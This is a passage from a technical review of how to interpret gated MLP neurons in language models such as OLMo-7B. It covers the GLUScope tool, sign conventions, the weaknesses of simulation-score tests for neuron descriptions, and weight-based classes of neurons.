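In February 2026, Gerstner and Schütze released GLUScope, which they built around those signs. They ran OLMo-7B-0424, a SwiGLU model with 352,256 neurons in 32 layers, on 45,734 texts sampled at random from Dolma, OLMo's training data. They cut each text off at 1,024 tokens, leaving slightly more than 20 million tokens.

For every neuron, they counted how often each of the four sign combinations occurred. Within each combination, they recorded the gate value, SiLU of the gate value, the linear value and the activation. For each of these quantities, they stored the average, the most extreme values and the texts that produced those extremes. Each list on a neuron's page on the GLUScope website shows 16 different texts, so one long document with many strong activations can't fill the list.

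The run took about five days on one GPU. An earlier run, for Gerstner and Schütze's 2025 paper, stored only each neuron's highest and lowest activations and took about 25 hours on a different GPU. The full dataset covers every neuron, while the website shows only a few that the developers selected. Hugging Face, which hosts the data, also lists a dataset for Gemma-2-2B. Gemma uses GEGLU, so comparing the two datasets could show whether negative gate values matter over a narrower range with GELU than with SiLU, as the formulas suggest. GLUScope can't directly handle mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks.

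Some older tools already show more than the texts with the highest activations. OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, made for small models such as GPT-2 small, shows texts from several ranges of a neuron's activations, including the lowest. This works well for plain neurons, but it would not fully separate the behaviours of a gated neuron. An activation of 1.5 can come from multiplying two positive values or two negative ones, and both kinds of text would fall in the same range.

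### The "again" neuron

Gerstner and Schütze demonstrate the tool on neuron 31.9634, the neuron from the previous section that raises the score of "again" after "once". It is number 9634 in the last layer, which is numbered 31 because they count layers from zero. Its output weights point in nearly the same direction as the vector the model uses to score "again", and its gate weights and input weights both point the opposite way.

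The vectors w_gate and w_in have a cosine similarity of 0.72, where 1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite. Because the vectors are so similar, Gerstner and Schütze expected the gate value and the linear value to have the same sign most of the time, which would make most activations positive. If inputs pointed in random directions, the signs would agree on about 75% of tokens, but in the recordings they agreed on at most 32%.

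| Gate value | Linear value | Share of tokens | Effect on "again" | Pattern in the strongest texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Under 15% | Raises it | None found |
| Positive | Negative | 67.7% | Lowers it | Next word is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| Negative | Positive | Under 15% | Lowers it | None found |
| Negative | Negative | 17.34% | Raises it | "Again" is the next word, or would fit |

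OLMo has no constants b that could shift a neuron's values up or down, so the imbalance between sign combinations must come from the residual stream, whose vectors evidently favour some directions over others. So we can't tell from the weights alone which sign combination is common.

The most readable texts are in the last row, where SiLU's output is negative, and a conventional search misses them. SiLU never goes below −0.278, so even the largest activation in this row, 1.58, required a linear value of at least 5.7 in magnitude. SiLU has no upper limit for positive gate values, and activations where both values are positive reach 3.48. These fill the list of highest activations. The strongest is on "door", followed in the text by "often", and the second strongest is on the last syllable of "volcanoes", followed by "body". Someone who saw only this list would probably conclude that the neuron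 has no clear meaning.

The "again" texts are near neither end of the activation range, so adding a list of the lowest activations wouldn't help find them. The lowest activations go down to −5.12 and come from the second row, with "meanwhile" and similar words. Sorting by absolute size would put the same texts first. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that a tool built for plain activation functions would have missed the "again" texts.

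However, 17.34% amounts to roughly 3.5 million tokens, and the page shows only the 16 strongest texts. "Again" can't be a plausible next word after one in six tokens of ordinary text, so most tokens in this row presumably have little to do with it. The recordings show a pattern in the strongest texts for one sign combination, but they don't show how far it continues among weaker ones.

### One neuron, two sign conventions

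Gerstner and Schütze's 2025 paper describes the same neuron with some signs reversed, so the two accounts at first seem to contradict each other. In the 2025 account, the output weights point away from "again" and the neuron, surprisingly, often activates positively, whereas in the 2026 account the weights point towards "again" and the surprise is that the neuron often activates negatively.

Both accounts are right. They differ only in the signs of w_in and w_out, and flipping both signs together doesn't change what a gated neuron computes.

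| | 2025 paper | GLUScope |
|---|---|---|
| w_gate points | Away from "again" | Away from "again" |
| w_in points | Towards "again" | Away from "again" |
| w_out points | Away from "again" | Towards "again" |
| Cosine of w_gate and w_in | −0.72 | 0.72 |
| Cosine of w_in and w_out | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Strongest activation before "Meanwhile" | 5.12 | −5.12 |
| Activation on "door" | −3.48 | 3.48 |
| Gate and linear value on "once" | Negative, positive | Negative, negative |

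In both versions the neuron lowers the score of "again" on most tokens and raises it after "once". But a list of the highest activations would show texts about "meanwhile" under the 2025 convention and the unrelated "door" and "volcanoes" texts under the other convention. Two researchers using the same method on the same model could therefore disagree about whether the neuron is interpretable only because they made different arbitrary choices of sign.

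The 2025 paper also offers a hypothesis for each behaviour that fits the weights and the texts. Before "meanwhile", the residual stream seems to contain evidence both for and against "again", and the neuron may keep "again" from competing with a similar word. On "door", the residual stream may point away from "again" as a side effect of superposition, and the neuron would then partly cancel that effect.

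### How unusual the "again" neuron is

The "again" neuron was one of six in the 2025 paper. The other five are much easier to read from extreme activations (signs as in that paper):

| Word the neuron affects | Highest activation | Lowest activation |
|---|---|---|
| "review" | 13.75 | −2.25 |
| "well" | 18.63 | −3.66 |
| "these" | 12.79 | −2.18 |
| "there" | 14.41 | −2.31 |
| "when" | 2.67 | −6.14 |
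| "again" | 5.12 | −3.48 |

In the first five rows, one extreme is more than twice as large in magnitude as the other, and the larger one has the readable texts. For example, the "well" neuron is strongest on "Oh" where the text continues ", well". One list is enough for these neurons, provided that it comes from the larger extreme. For the "when" neuron that is the negative extreme, which the usual procedure leaves out.

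The "when" neuron also shows that extreme examples can reflect oddities in the data. Many of its most negative activations occur on "at" where the text calls for "at once". Gerstner and Schütze traced one such passage, in which "at" precedes "as soon as", and found what looked like another version of it with "at when". They suspect that a program produced both by swapping synonyms, and that the model saw such text in training. The neuron may therefore reflect patterns produced by automatic paraphrasing as much as anything about the word "when".

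### Gate frequency and the direction of writing

GLUScope's data cover every neuron, so they also allow comparisons that don't require anyone to interpret texts. Gerstner and Schütze report a strong negative correlation between how often a neuron's gate value is positive and the cosine similarity of its w_in and w_out, though they give no coefficient. Neurons whose gates are positive on many tokens tend to have input and output weights that point in opposite directions.

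If w_out points exactly opposite to w_in and the gate value is positive, the neuron shrinks the residual stream's component along w_in, whether that component is positive or negative. So the correlation suggests that neurons with frequently positive gates mostly shrink this component, and that neurons with rarely positive gates are more likely to amplify it. The "again" neuron fits this pattern, with a cosine of −0.85 and a positive gate on at least two-thirds of tokens. Gerstner and Schütze classify neurons by weight geometry using the same cosine. It doesn't depend on the sign convention, since reversing both vectors leaves it unchanged and it doesn't involve the gate.

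GPT-2 has a similar regularity. Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all neurons with very high activation frequencies had input and output weights in nearly opposite directions. Most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the network, and they were not universal. They list the finding among results that they "do not fully understand". The correlation in OLMo is slightly different and more surprising. In GPT-2, w_in determines how often the neuron is active, whereas in OLMo that role belongs to w_gate, which determines how often the gate is positive. Nothing in the formula for a gated neuron links that frequency to the angle between w_in and w_out.

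*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) studies the gate weights of Llama and Gemma neurons rather than the input weights, because the gate's activation is "mostly positive" and therefore easier to analyse. If how often a neuron's gate is positive correlates with its weights in these models, as it does in OLMo, "mostly positive" will describe some neurons better than others. The "again" neuron's gate is also mostly positive, but its most readable texts are those where the gate is negative.

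### Why matching texts don't reveal the effect

Even a consistent set of texts can mislead about what a neuron does to the output. Gurnee and colleagues describe suppression neurons in GPT-2, which lower the scores of a group of related tokens but are active far more often when the next token belongs to that group. One of them lowers the scores of years, yet it is active mostly just before a year such as 1970, so someone who saw only its texts would likely conclude that it predicts years. Gurnee and colleagues think such neurons activate when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that they help the model avoid overconfidence.

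This problem already existed with ReLU. In OPT, over 80% of token detectors (neurons that respond to particular tokens) remove information about those tokens from the residual stream. Voita and colleagues found this by looking at the neurons' output weights as well as the texts that activate them.

The weights and recordings together show the direction of the "again" neuron's effect, since the neuron is in the last layer and its contribution goes almost directly into the scores of the next word. They don't show whether the contribution matters. It may be small, because that layer alone has 11,008 neurons, the neuron's largest activation on the "again" texts is only 1.58, and "again" already ranks highly there before the neuron acts.

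It is also unclear how many neurons are like this one. Gerstner and Schütze drew their six examples from neurons whose output weights strongly affect a small set of words. They count 1,729 of these, or 0.5% of the model's neurons. Within each weight class they generally took the neuron with the most concentrated effect, and all six are in the last four layers. They acknowledge that this could be seen as cherry-picking. A random sample of neurons from the GLUScope data, judged by readers who don't know which sign combination they are looking at, would give a much better estimate of how often the negative side of a gate has a readable meaning.

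## Testing neuron descriptions that rest on the highest activations

A description such as "this neuron responds to years" is a prediction about every text, including those nobody examined before writing it. A description based on the highest activations can be wrong in two ways. The neuron may respond to other things at weaker positive activations, which can happen in any network, including one with ReLU. Its negative activations may also follow a pattern of their own, which can happen only with gating or with a smooth function such as GELU. Researchers have documented many failures at weaker positive activations, but they have barely tested descriptions against negative ones.

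### The simulation score

The usual automated test comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They worked at OpenAI and applied it to all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that uses GELU. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure:

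1. Run GPT-2 XL on 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, and pick the five excerpts that contain the neuron's highest activations.
2. Show GPT-4 these excerpts with the neuron's activation beside each token, and ask it for a short description.
3. Give only the description to a simulator (also GPT-4), which predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some new excerpts, on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

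The simulation score is 1 if the predicted activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the actual ones, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) report in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that each test used ten new excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random.

Most descriptions scored poorly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports an average score of 0.15, and scores fell in deeper layers. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, reached 0.8. Lee and colleagues tried four other ways of presenting the excerpts. With GPT-4 writing the descriptions and a weaker model simulating activations, randomly chosen neurons averaged about 0.12 in every format, so the prompt's layout was probably not the main problem.

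Bills and colleagues also looked for directions that are easier to describe than neurons. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that the method starts with a random direction in a layer, describes it, adjusts it to better fit the simulator's predictions, and repeats. In layer 10, these directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Because the procedure maximises this score, the gap is weaker evidence than it seems that directions are easier to describe than neurons.

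### What the score leaves out

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that the software set every negative activation to zero and converted the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10 before giving them to GPT-4. For neurons active on fewer than 20% of tokens, the software used a prompt that listed only tokens with non-zero values, so any token with a negative activation was left out. The simulator couldn't predict negative activations either, because its scale starts at 0.

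In a plain GELU layer, failing to predict the negative activations hardly affects the simulation score. Suppose a neuron's pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution, and a simulator predicts every positive activation exactly but gives 0 for every negative one. Its predictions would still have a correlation of 0.995 with the true activations, because GELU's negative outputs are so small. A high simulation score in GPT-2 XL is therefore compatible with any pattern in the negative activations, including one that later layers use.

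In a gated layer, the same rule, which maps negative activations to 0 and each neuron's maximum to 10, would discard much more. If a gated neuron's activations follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the same simulator would reach a correlation of only 0.86. With more extreme values on both sides, the correlation falls towards 0.71. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) nevertheless reuses the rule for other models. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses the 0-to-10 scale for sparse autoencoders, where it does no harm if the coefficients can't be negative. That paper also attributes most of the variance in such scores to choices in the testing pipeline, which is a reason not to compare scores from different studies too closely.

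Weaker positive activations also have little effect on the score, because half of the test excerpts come from the top of the range. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI interprets a score of 0.8 as covering most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is much narrower than all of its behaviour. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* also reports that scores fell when Bills and colleagues based descriptions on tokens with lower activations too. This drop is weak evidence for using only top examples, because the test favours them. A description that also covers weaker responses is likely to be broader, and it would then predict the top excerpts less precisely.

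### Testing the best descriptions in GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues tested the descriptions that had scored highest. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons they counted with scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences. Huang and colleagues also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether those tokens fitted the description.

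On average, 64% of the strings that fitted a description activated the neuron, and 50% of the strings that activated the neuron fitted its description. The F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for descriptions paired with random neurons. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

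A poor description can still get a high simulation score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the score drops only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%. Among the 300 neurons, simulation score and F1 had a correlation of −0.1. However, the simulation scores were all at least 0.8, so they had little variation to correlate with F1.

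Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active when its activation was above zero and treated every negative value as "off", so these errors don't come from overlooked patterns in the negative activations. The descriptions could have failed in the same way in a ReLU network. Counting every activation above zero may make the descriptions look slightly worse than they are, because a GELU activation of 0.01 counts as active even though it has almost no effect.

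Huang and colleagues then tested whether the described neurons affect the output. In their hypothetical example, the model processes "The year after 2023 is" with one neuron set to the activation it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. This test kept negative activations, because it copied whatever value the neuron had. Huang and colleagues applied it to groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places, using tasks such as converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. These groups usually changed the answer no more often than randomly chosen neurons did, and only the groups with descriptions about numbers did better.

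Picking neurons whose activations correlated with the concept worked far better than picking them by their descriptions. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect. So the layer contained neurons that mattered for the task, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them. No single neuron changed the model's answer in any of the tasks tested.

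### Weaker activations in ReLU networks

The clearest evidence that top examples are insufficient comes from image networks with ReLU. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how a neuron's effect is spread over its inputs by setting each neuron in ResNet-50, a ReLU image classifier, to zero in turn. A neuron here is a channel that covers the whole image, and they ranked images by its average activation. For each image, they averaged the change in accuracy and the change in loss, then added up the sizes of these average changes.

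| Images with the highest activations | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

Each of the top 100 images matters about eight times as much as an average image, but together they account for very little of the effect because there are so few. MILAN, an older description method, uses only the top 15. Effects were more concentrated in later layers. The top 10% of images accounted for 39% of the effect in the last group of layers and 12% in the first layer. The network uses ReLU, so a smooth activation function can't explain these results.

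These percentages probably don't carry over to language models, where neurons can be much sparser. In the OPT models, an average neuron is active on 3–4% of tokens, and those tokens account for its whole effect. But in a sample of 20 million tokens, that is still more than 600,000, far more than anyone reads to describe a neuron.

Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of the probabilities that concepts such as "dog" and "pet" appear in the image. They fit the weights to the neuron's activations on all images and keep at most ten concepts. One ResNet-50 neuron responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Methods that use only the neuron's top images miss its response to these animals.

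They then scored the descriptions with a version of the simulation test that uses images from the whole activation range. The table compares their method with CLIP-Dissect, the best of the older methods, which relies on top activations:

| Network | Activation function | CLIP-Dissect | Weighted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18 | ReLU | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| VGG-16 | ReLU | 0.23 | 0.50 |
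| ViT-B/16 | GELU | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32 | GELU | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The weighted descriptions roughly doubled the score in the ReLU networks. Some of this gain is expected because, unlike the older descriptions, they were fitted to the whole range of activations. The two GELU networks have the lowest scores, but the activation function is unlikely to be the main reason, because ViT-B/16 scores much closer to ResNet-50, a ReLU network, than to ViT-L/32, the other GELU network. The formulas keep negative activations, but GELU's are small and would barely affect a correlation, as in GPT-2 XL.

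Even the better descriptions were far from complete. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced a neuron's activations with those predicted from its description and measured how much the loss changed. The resulting ablation score is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for always predicting the average. In the last group of layers in ResNet-50, their descriptions averaged 0.07 and the best older method averaged 0.02. They note that Bills and colleagues got similar results in GPT-2 XL, where most descriptions scored close to 0 on a comparable test with random excerpts.

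La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, describe each range of a neuron's activations separately. They divide the non-zero activations into groups, from lowest to highest. For each group, they search for the logical combination of labelled concepts, such as "cat OR dog", that best matches the parts of the images where the neuron's activation falls in that range. Older methods of this type describe only the top 0.5% of activations.

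Lowering that threshold changed which kinds of concept the search returned. La Rosa and colleagues found some activation ranges in which neurons don't specialise in any concept, and others where the concepts become more specific as activations rise. They also warn that a set of neurons may look uninterpretable at high activations yet be interpretable at lower ones, or the reverse. The resulting descriptions are long, and Oikarinen and Weng object that five ranges with three concepts each are hard to understand as a description of one neuron. The method groups only non-zero activations, so in a GELU network it would need another way to decide which inputs to leave out.

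### Separate descriptions for each sign

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a SwiGLU model. They were among the first to describe negative activations on a large scale. For each neuron, they collected the texts with the most positive activations and those with the most negative ones, and wrote a separate description for each set. The whole project cost about $21,000.

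In one of their examples, a neuron's most negative activations are on texts about the Pacific Northwest, including Portland and Puget Sound. Its most positive activations are on texts that mention the eastern Sierra or beer from the East Coast. Someone who looked only at the positive activations would think the neuron responds to "east", but it seems to distinguish east from west.

Choi and colleagues tested descriptions of 100 randomly chosen neurons, with one sign chosen at random for each. With a simulator they had trained for the task, the automatic descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.61, and descriptions by a human expert scored 0.55. With an ordinary language model as the simulator, the automatic descriptions scored 0.38 and the human ones 0.34. All four scores are well above the 0.15 for GPT-2 XL, but the comparison isn't fair. Choi and colleagues used a different model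 and different texts, and they tested each description on 20 top excerpts and only five random ones, so top excerpts made up 80% of the test instead of half.

They averaged their scores over both signs and didn't report them separately. Comparing the two averages would probably reveal little anyway, because the sign of a gated neuron's activation is a convention, so neither sign should score better across many neurons. Comparing each neuron's better-scoring sign with its worse-scoring one would be more useful. If the worse one still scored well, a list of examples from only one sign would usually leave out something interpretable.

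Separating activations by sign also leaves different sign combinations in the same list, so each list will mostly show the combination that produces larger activations. This method would therefore have missed the "again" texts in OLMo, which GLUScope's four lists include.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions don't cover weaker activations. The model behaviour they wanted to understand sometimes depended on activations outside the top range. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible.

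In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) treated each gated neuron as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative. They compared these with the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using only a few active features at a time. They scored each feature by how easily its examples could be told apart from those of other features. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a GEGLU model, neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples were top activations. When the examples came from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably further than the transcoder features' scores.

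Shabalin and Piotrowski had already separated positive from negative activations, so mixing the two can't have caused this drop. Even within one sign, a neuron's weaker activations differ from its strongest ones. They found that these weaker activations form several groups, each with its own coherent theme.

The transcoders also provide some evidence that both signs deserve attention. Many transcoder features closely match a single neuron, and a matched neuron most often has two such features, roughly one for each sign, even though the transcoder was not explicitly set up to treat the signs separately. These features are active only about a third as often as their neurons, so they seem to represent the stronger activations and leave out many of the weaker ones.

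Descriptions based on a neuron's weights may cover more of its activation range. In direct comparisons, Avrahamy and colleagues found that such descriptions won two to three times as often as descriptions based on top examples. But none of these studies tests whether a complete description of a gated neuron predicts both the sign and the size of its activation on ordinary text. A first test could use Choi and colleagues' data to give a simulator both descriptions of a neuron, have it predict values from −10 to 10, and score its predictions on randomly chosen excerpts.

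## Reading a gated neuron from its weights

A neuron's weights determine what it does on any text, including texts an interpreter hasn't examined. In a gated layer, two of a neuron's three weight vectors, w_gate and w_in, read from the residual stream, and the third, w_out, writes to it. All three have the same number of dimensions as the residual stream, so an interpreter can check whether a neuron writes the direction it reads, the opposite direction, or an unrelated one. Gerstner and Schütze based their 2025 classification of gated neurons on this comparison, which takes less than a minute per model and covers every neuron.

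### Three cosines and six classes

In an ungated layer, one cosine, cos(w_in, w_out), is enough to tell how a neuron's output relates to its input. Suppose w_in reads evidence that the next word is "review". The neuron adds more of that evidence if the cosine is close to 1, removes some if it is close to −1, and writes something else if it is close to 0.

A gated neuron has three cosines, one for each pair of its weight vectors w_gate, w_in and w_out. Reversing both w_in and w_out doesn't change what the neuron does, but it flips the sign of cos(w_gate, w_out), so Gerstner and Schütze use only the size of that cosine. They use both the size and the sign of cos(w_in, w_out). They treat a cosine as clearly different from zero if its size is above 0.5. The examples below assume a positive gate value.

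| Class | cos(w_in, w_out) | Size of cos(w_gate, w_out) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Both reading vectors detect "review", and the neuron adds more of it |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | If a verb is expected, the neuron strengthens any evidence for or against "review" |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | Both reading vectors detect "review", and the neuron removes some of it |
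| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | If a verb is expected, the neuron weakens any evidence for or against "review" |
| Proportional change | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Where "review" is present, the neuron adds more if a verb is expected and subtracts some if not |
| Orthogonal output | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Below 0.5 | The neuron reads "a verb is expected" and "the text is about books", and writes "review" |

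The third cosine, between w_gate and w_in, doesn't affect the class. Gerstner and Schütze add the label "atypical" when this cosine doesn't fit the other two.

The threshold of 0.5 is far above chance. Each vector in OLMo-7B has 4,096 entries, and the cosine of two random directions is typically within about 0.02 of zero. But 0.5 is a loose standard for saying that a neuron writes what it reads. At that threshold, the vectors are 60 degrees apart, so only a quarter of the squared length of w_out lies along the direction the neuron reads.

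The six neurons that Gerstner and Schütze chose as examples, one per class, show how much depends on the cut-off:

| Word the neuron affects | Class | cos(w_gate, w_out) | cos(w_in, w_out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "review" | Enrichment | 0.505 | 0.706 |
| "well" | Conditional enrichment | 0.412 | 0.598 |
| "again" | Depletion | 0.722 | −0.854 |
| "these" | Conditional depletion | −0.499 | −0.578 |
| "when" | Proportional change | 0.581 | −0.418 |
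| "there" | Orthogonal output | −0.406 | 0.067 |

A threshold of 0.49 would make the "these" neuron a depletion neuron, and a threshold of 0.51 would move the "review" neuron to conditional enrichment. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that the line between conditional and unconditional classes is somewhat arbitrary, and that conditional neurons often behave like their unconditional counterparts.

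### Which classes occur in which layers

Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons of 12 gated models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons belong to the first five classes, whose neurons write to a direction they read. The share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons.

In all 12 models, the median of cos(w_in, w_out) is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. Conditional enrichment neurons dominate the early-middle layers, while the few late neurons that write to a direction they read are often depletion or proportional change neurons. The details vary more between models. In Yi-6B, 68% of neurons in the first layer are conditional enrichment neurons. Their share then falls to almost zero before rising to around 25% per layer in layers 11 to 17. OLMo-1B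 has many conditional depletion neurons, with a peak of 17% in layer 9 of 16.

For OLMo-7B, the paper gives counts for the whole model. With typical and atypical neurons combined, they are:

| Class | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 54.6% |
| Conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Proportional change | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Conditional depletion | 12,483 | 3.5% |
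| Depletion | 847 | 0.2% |
| Enrichment | 260 | 0.1% |

The "again" neuron therefore belongs to a class that makes up about one in 400 neurons. The six examples also all come from late layers, so they are little help in understanding the many conditional enrichment neurons in the early-middle layers.

Pure cases are rare. In most layers, the largest group of neurons has a cosine between w_in and w_out that is clearly positive but well below 1. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that these neurons usually add something related to what they read, as when a neuron reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin". Many orthogonal output neurons also write partly along or against what they read, but too weakly to reach the threshold, so the class boundaries split continuous groups of neurons.

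Gerstner and Schütze suggest that conditional enrichment neurons help with factual recall. According to Geva et al. (2023), early layers add related attributes to a name's vector, and later layers pick out the one needed. Some neurons fit this idea, such as one in layer 4 of OLMo-7B that is active on "Egypt" and promotes "ian", as in "Egyptian". But Gerstner and Schütze say they found such neurons for "not very systematic reasons", and they left to later work the ablation experiments that could test the idea.

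### Two tests for one concept

Gerstner and Schütze found that w_gate and w_in often test for the same concept, even though the two vectors are close to perpendicular in most neurons. They call this double checking. In their two-dimensional example, w_gate = (1, 0), w_in = (0, 1), and the concept is the direction (1, 1). The two reading vectors are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept.

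They argue that double checking makes detection more precise. If both reading vectors are (1, 0), the neuron is active on the half of the plane where the first coordinate is positive. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), its activation is positive only where both coordinates are positive, which is a quarter of the plane. This is exactly right for a ReLU gate. With SiLU, the activations are:

| Input | Both reading vectors are (1, 0) | w_gate = (1, 0), w_in = (0, 1) |
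|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| (2, −2) | 3.52 | −3.52 |
| (−2, 2) | 0.48 | −0.48 |
| (−2, −2) | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The effect in the second row matters most for interpretation. It would be the same size with ReLU, apart from the rounding of the curve near zero. When the gate detects the concept but the linear value is negative, the double-checking neuron subtracts w_out as strongly as it would add it for a positive linear value of the same size. One OLMo-7B neuron seems to use this. All three of its vectors relate to cities, and it is active on "Paris". If w_in doesn't also indicate that the text is about a city, the neuron promotes related readings of "Paris", such as a national government.

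The last two rows come from SiLU's negative outputs. If a neuron's two reading vectors are identical, its gate output and linear value always share a sign, so its activation is never negative. The activation is weakly positive even when the input points opposite to those vectors.

Double checking also shows that perpendicular vectors can represent nearly the same concept. Similar vectors can represent different concepts, such as "Ireland" and "Dublin", so a cosine alone doesn't establish whether two vectors represent the same thing. Some examples of double checking are also less clear than others. The reading vectors of the "there" neuron have a cosine of −0.03, but those of the "these" neuron have a cosine of 0.50, so its two tests overlap considerably.

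### A weakly negative gate reverses the class

The class names describe what a neuron does when its gate value is positive. If w_out points the same way as w_in, the contribution SiLU(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x) · w_out then strengthens x's component along w_in. When the gate value is negative, SiLU's output is also negative, so the same neuron weakens that component.

| Class | Gate value positive | Gate value weakly negative |
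|---|---|---|
| Enrichment and conditional enrichment | Strengthens what w_in reads | Weakens it |
| Depletion and conditional depletion | Weakens what w_in reads | Strengthens it |
| Proportional change and orthogonal output | Adds w_out if the linear value is positive, subtracts it if negative | Subtracts w_out if the linear value is positive, adds it if negative |

The "again" neuron is a depletion neuron that strengthens "again" after "once" for this reason.

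A proportional change neuron can strengthen what is already in the residual stream even when a negative gate value reverses the direction it writes. Suppose w_gate and w_out both point towards "review". A negative gate value then means that the residual stream points away from "review", and if the linear value is positive, the neuron pushes it further away.

For a given linear value, the reversed effect is small, because SiLU and GELU have only small negative outputs. The reversal can still dominate a neuron's average behaviour if its gate is negative on most tokens. For example, suppose the gate value is 2 on one token in 20 and −1 on the other 19, with linear values of equal size. SiLU gives 1.76 once and −0.27 nineteen times, so the negative outputs add up to almost three times the positive one in size. If w_in and w_out point the same way, this neuron strengthens what it reads on one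 token and weakens it slightly on the other 19.

Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, found this to be common in at least one model. They calculated how a neuron's activation responds to a small change in its input x, which for a SwiGLU neuron is

SiLU(w_gate · x) · w_in + SiLU′(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x) · w_gate

where SiLU′ is the slope of SiLU. They adjusted this vector for the normalisation step, averaged it over a sample of text, and took its dot product with w_out. A negative result means that, on average, the neuron pushes back against changes in the direction it reads.

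In the first block of OLMo-1B, only one neuron in 200 has w_in and w_out pointing in broadly opposite directions. The weights suggest that nearly all the others should strengthen what they read, but by Oh and colleagues' measure, all but one in 200 weaken it. The sign of the cosine between w_in and w_out is therefore misleading for almost all of the block's neurons.

The disagreement developed during training. In the early part of the network, the two measures agreed for 80% of neurons after 4 billion tokens and for 17% by the end. Over the same period, the share of neurons there with a negative average gate value rose from 18% to 84%. When Oh and colleagues excluded the terms from tokens with negative gate values, agreement rose to between 90% and 92% in every gated model they tested. In models with a ReLU gate, which has no negative outputs, the measures agreed for 97% of neurons without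 any exclusion. So the disagreement comes from the negative outputs of smooth gates, not from gating alone.

This is a serious problem for weight-based classes, partly because the label "conditional enrichment" is likely to be least reliable for the neurons with the highest cosine between w_in and w_out. In their recordings of OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found that the higher this cosine is, the less often a neuron's gate tends to be positive. However, an average over many tokens can hide a few important ones. The "Egypt" neuron could add useful attributes on the token "Egypt" and slightly weaken the same direction on all other tokens, which would fit both the recall hypothesis and Oh and colleagues' measurements.

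The problem may be smaller in other models. In the layers of Gemma 3 4B that Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled, most neurons rarely had negative gate values. Strong activations had a positive gate value, and their linear values were positive about as often as negative. The direction that best described what drove these activations was close to w_gate. Someone interpreting such a neuron can mostly ignore the reversal, but still has to explain both positive and negative activations.

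Gerstner continued the classification with AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze in a 2026 paper, *Weakening Neurons*, whose subtitle attributes "outsize influence" to these neurons. According to Oh and colleagues, the paper uses the same cosine to divide gated neurons into strengthening and weakening ones, compares them with mismatched pairs of input and output vectors, and accounts for the minus sign that a negative gate introduces. The new names fit the behaviour better than "enrichment" and "depletion" because a neuron can strengthen a direction without adding new information.

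### The contrast with GPT-2 and OPT

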